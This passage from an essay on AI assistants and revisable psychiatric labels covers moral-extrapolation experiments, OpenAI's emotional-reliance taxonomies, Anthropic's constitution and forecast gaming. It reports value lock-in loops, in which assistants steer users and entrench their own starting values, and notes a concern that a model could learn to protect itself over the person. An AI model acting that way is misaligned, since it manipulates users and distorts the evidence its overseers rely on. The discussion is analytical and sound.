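| Extrapolate one century, continuing | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolate one century, starting afresh | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Extrapolate two centuries, continuing | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Extrapolate two centuries, starting afresh | 29.5 | 29.8 |

Even on a test designed to reward foresight, the highest score went to a system that simply followed each century's values without extrapolating. With RLHF, extrapolating two centuries ahead scored highest, but this may have had little to do with foresight, because the same method also came first with RLHF on a separate test of following present values. Qiu and colleagues attribute that second result to the method's greater stability. Some training runs damaged a model's ability to follow instructions at all, and a round with no usable answers scored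 zero. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

The stand-ins are also poor substitutes for historical people. Qiu and colleagues made them by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and used another modern model to put the old documents into modern English. When they asked the larger thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. On some moral questions, the stand-ins hardly differed from one century to the next, so a system could score well without predicting much. The texts are overwhelmingly in English, and the tests used only the small models.

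Qiu and colleagues also point out that extrapolation can't produce new concepts, which they think have driven much of moral progress. Projecting opinions about homosexuality forward from 1970 would not have produced Spitzer's definition of disorder. Their scoring measures whether a system came closer to later values, not whether people had good reasons for adopting them, so a system could score well by predicting fashion. Because the test moves in steps of a century, it provides very little evidence about whether anyone could predict what a committee will do in the next 15 years.

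### When a system protects its own labels

Continual updating works only if the evidence can still change. A widely used assistant may influence the same people it learns from, and so preserve the values it started with. Researchers call this value lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added confidence, and then learn from people who have heard them. The paper predicts that this will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. It also claims the first real-world evidence that the loop reinforces users' beliefs, but this falls far short of showing that whole populations will get stuck.

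*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models users and their assistants and finds lock-in, which it attributes partly to a "trust trap". When an assistant closely matches a user's values, she comes to trust it, so she uses it more and it influences her more. If the assistant learned her values once and never updated them, its influence keeps her tied to her old preferences. She can still overrule it but may no longer notice when she should.

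A fixed label could cause lock-in by preventing the evidence against it from appearing. If AI assistants had existed in 1950 and had steered every gay man toward treatment, Evelyn Hooker might have struggled to find enough gay men outside psychiatric care for her comparison. Researchers in 1970 might then have concluded from the available data that the assistants had been right.

Qiu and colleagues simulated this kind of loop by training the stand-in for humans on the AI system's answers as well as on text from the next century. The best method for following current values scored 38.6 out of 45, and the best method for extrapolating them scored 39.0, so predicting future values offered no clear protection. Extrapolation with RLHF broke the models and produced no score.

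Nobody knows how strong the loop will be in practice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls its long-run effects "genuinely unknown" and suggests they will depend partly on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on the advice. It also questions whether researchers can still find a group of people AI hasn't influenced.

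If they can't, the next best option is to compare people with different amounts of exposure. The developer of the widow's assistant could record which users the assistant steered, and give little weight to their later agreement that steering was right. The developer could look instead at how bereaved people fare when they use other assistants or none. Asking also helps here, because it leaves some widows free to continue, so the developer can see what happens to them.

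### How developers define unhealthy reliance and delusion

Developers already train labels of this kind into their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and "emotional reliance" on AI. The reliance guide is meant to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This standard resembles the DSM's requirement of distress or impairment, and a widow who has kept her friends and her job would not obviously meet it.

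The company's own example is less careful. A user remarks that he likes talking to AI more than to real people, but doesn't mention any damage. The model replies warmly but tells him that it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it easier. In the widow's terms, the reply both steers and asks, although the user has only expressed a preference.

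OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 97 percent of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 percent for the previous version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27 to 92 percent. These scores come from automated grading and measure how closely the model follows the guides, so they can't show whether the guides are right. If a label is mistaken, a higher score means the model applies the mistake more reliably.

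The definitions are new and still changing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance before the company's new test gave the August version of GPT-5 that score of about 50 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the tests may change. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and when several judged the same response, they agreed on whether it was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

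False alarms are a further reason for caution. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose this is the true share, and a detector catches 99 percent of these users while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag about 149 and wrongly flag about 999, so only 13 percent of flagged users would show these signs. With the widow's payoffs, a credence of 0.13 would favor complying. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives.

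The delusion label seems less likely to be revised because it depends more on facts. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the model tells him that nothing outside him can do this. Experts are unlikely to decide in 20 years that he was right. The rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs is harder to apply to a widow who says that her dead husband heard her last night, because she may be deluded, religious, or speaking loosely.

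Anthropic gives more weight to the individual's own view. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They also warn against training the model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, because the model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

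This suits uncertain labels better than a fixed list of unhealthy behaviors does, since two widows with the same habit can get different responses. But the model still has to predict what each widow would endorse, and it will draw on current ideas about healthy grief. Askell and colleagues tell it to use humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about what it means to be good for someone. In 1965 that wisdom would have included the belief that homosexuality was an illness.

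They also expect parts of the document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and plan to revise it. By the averaging rule, this general expectation doesn't justify changing any particular passage now, because it doesn't show which passages are wrong or in what direction. Forecasts about individual labels could provide that information.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts, campaigns and people who need help

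If a forecast changes how assistants treat a label, it may help bring about the revision it predicts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) discusses this as "performative prediction". Suppose a forecast of a 40 percent chance of revision leads millions of assistants to stop steering widows away from memorials, and clinicians get used to this. The chance of revision rises to 60 percent, but the extra 20 points come entirely from imitation. An assistant that treated every revision as equally good evidence would lower its credence in the label to 0.56, and might make revision even more likely.

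The assistants should treat a revision that only copies them as no revision at all, because it gives them no new information. The calculation is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.69, as before. Separating these revisions from independent ones will be difficult, but forecasters could make their estimates before developers use them, and later compare countries where the assistants are common with countries where they are rare. A published forecast could also make revision less likely by prompting the label's defenders to organize.

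Campaigns are a harder problem, because a method that gives weight to visible objections also gives people a reason to manufacture them. A company that sells digital memorials might pay for favorable studies or encourage satisfied customers to write to the committee. If the company could raise the forecast from 25 to 35 percent, the assistant would switch from steering to asking. Opponents of memorials could use the same tactics to lower the forecast. Users may also distort the evidence without an organized campaign. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises this risk for politics.

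Forecasters can protect themselves by relying more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as death rates, large trials and decisions by independent bodies. The structure of the decision also limits the damage. Even if the company convinced everyone that an evidence-based revision was certain, the assistant's credence would fall only to 0.3, and it would still ask rather than silently comply.

The most serious objection is that doubts about labels will keep help from people who are ill. At a credence of 0.69, the widow probably does have a disorder. If she does, asking is worth only 2 to her, while steering would have been worth 6. The assistant asks because steering would be so damaging if she were well. Across many such cases, asking does more good than harm, but the widows who needed a firmer response don't get one.

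When delay is dangerous, the payoffs should change even if the credence doesn't. Suppose the assistant is talking to someone who may have anorexia, and "steering" means firmly urging her to get treatment. If she is ill, asking and waiting is now worth −40 and complying −60, because she could die. The other payoffs stay the same. The assistant should then urge treatment whenever its credence in disorder is above 0.22. Even if the judgment were certain to be revised, that would not be a reason to wait if the revision left the assistant's credence at 0.3.
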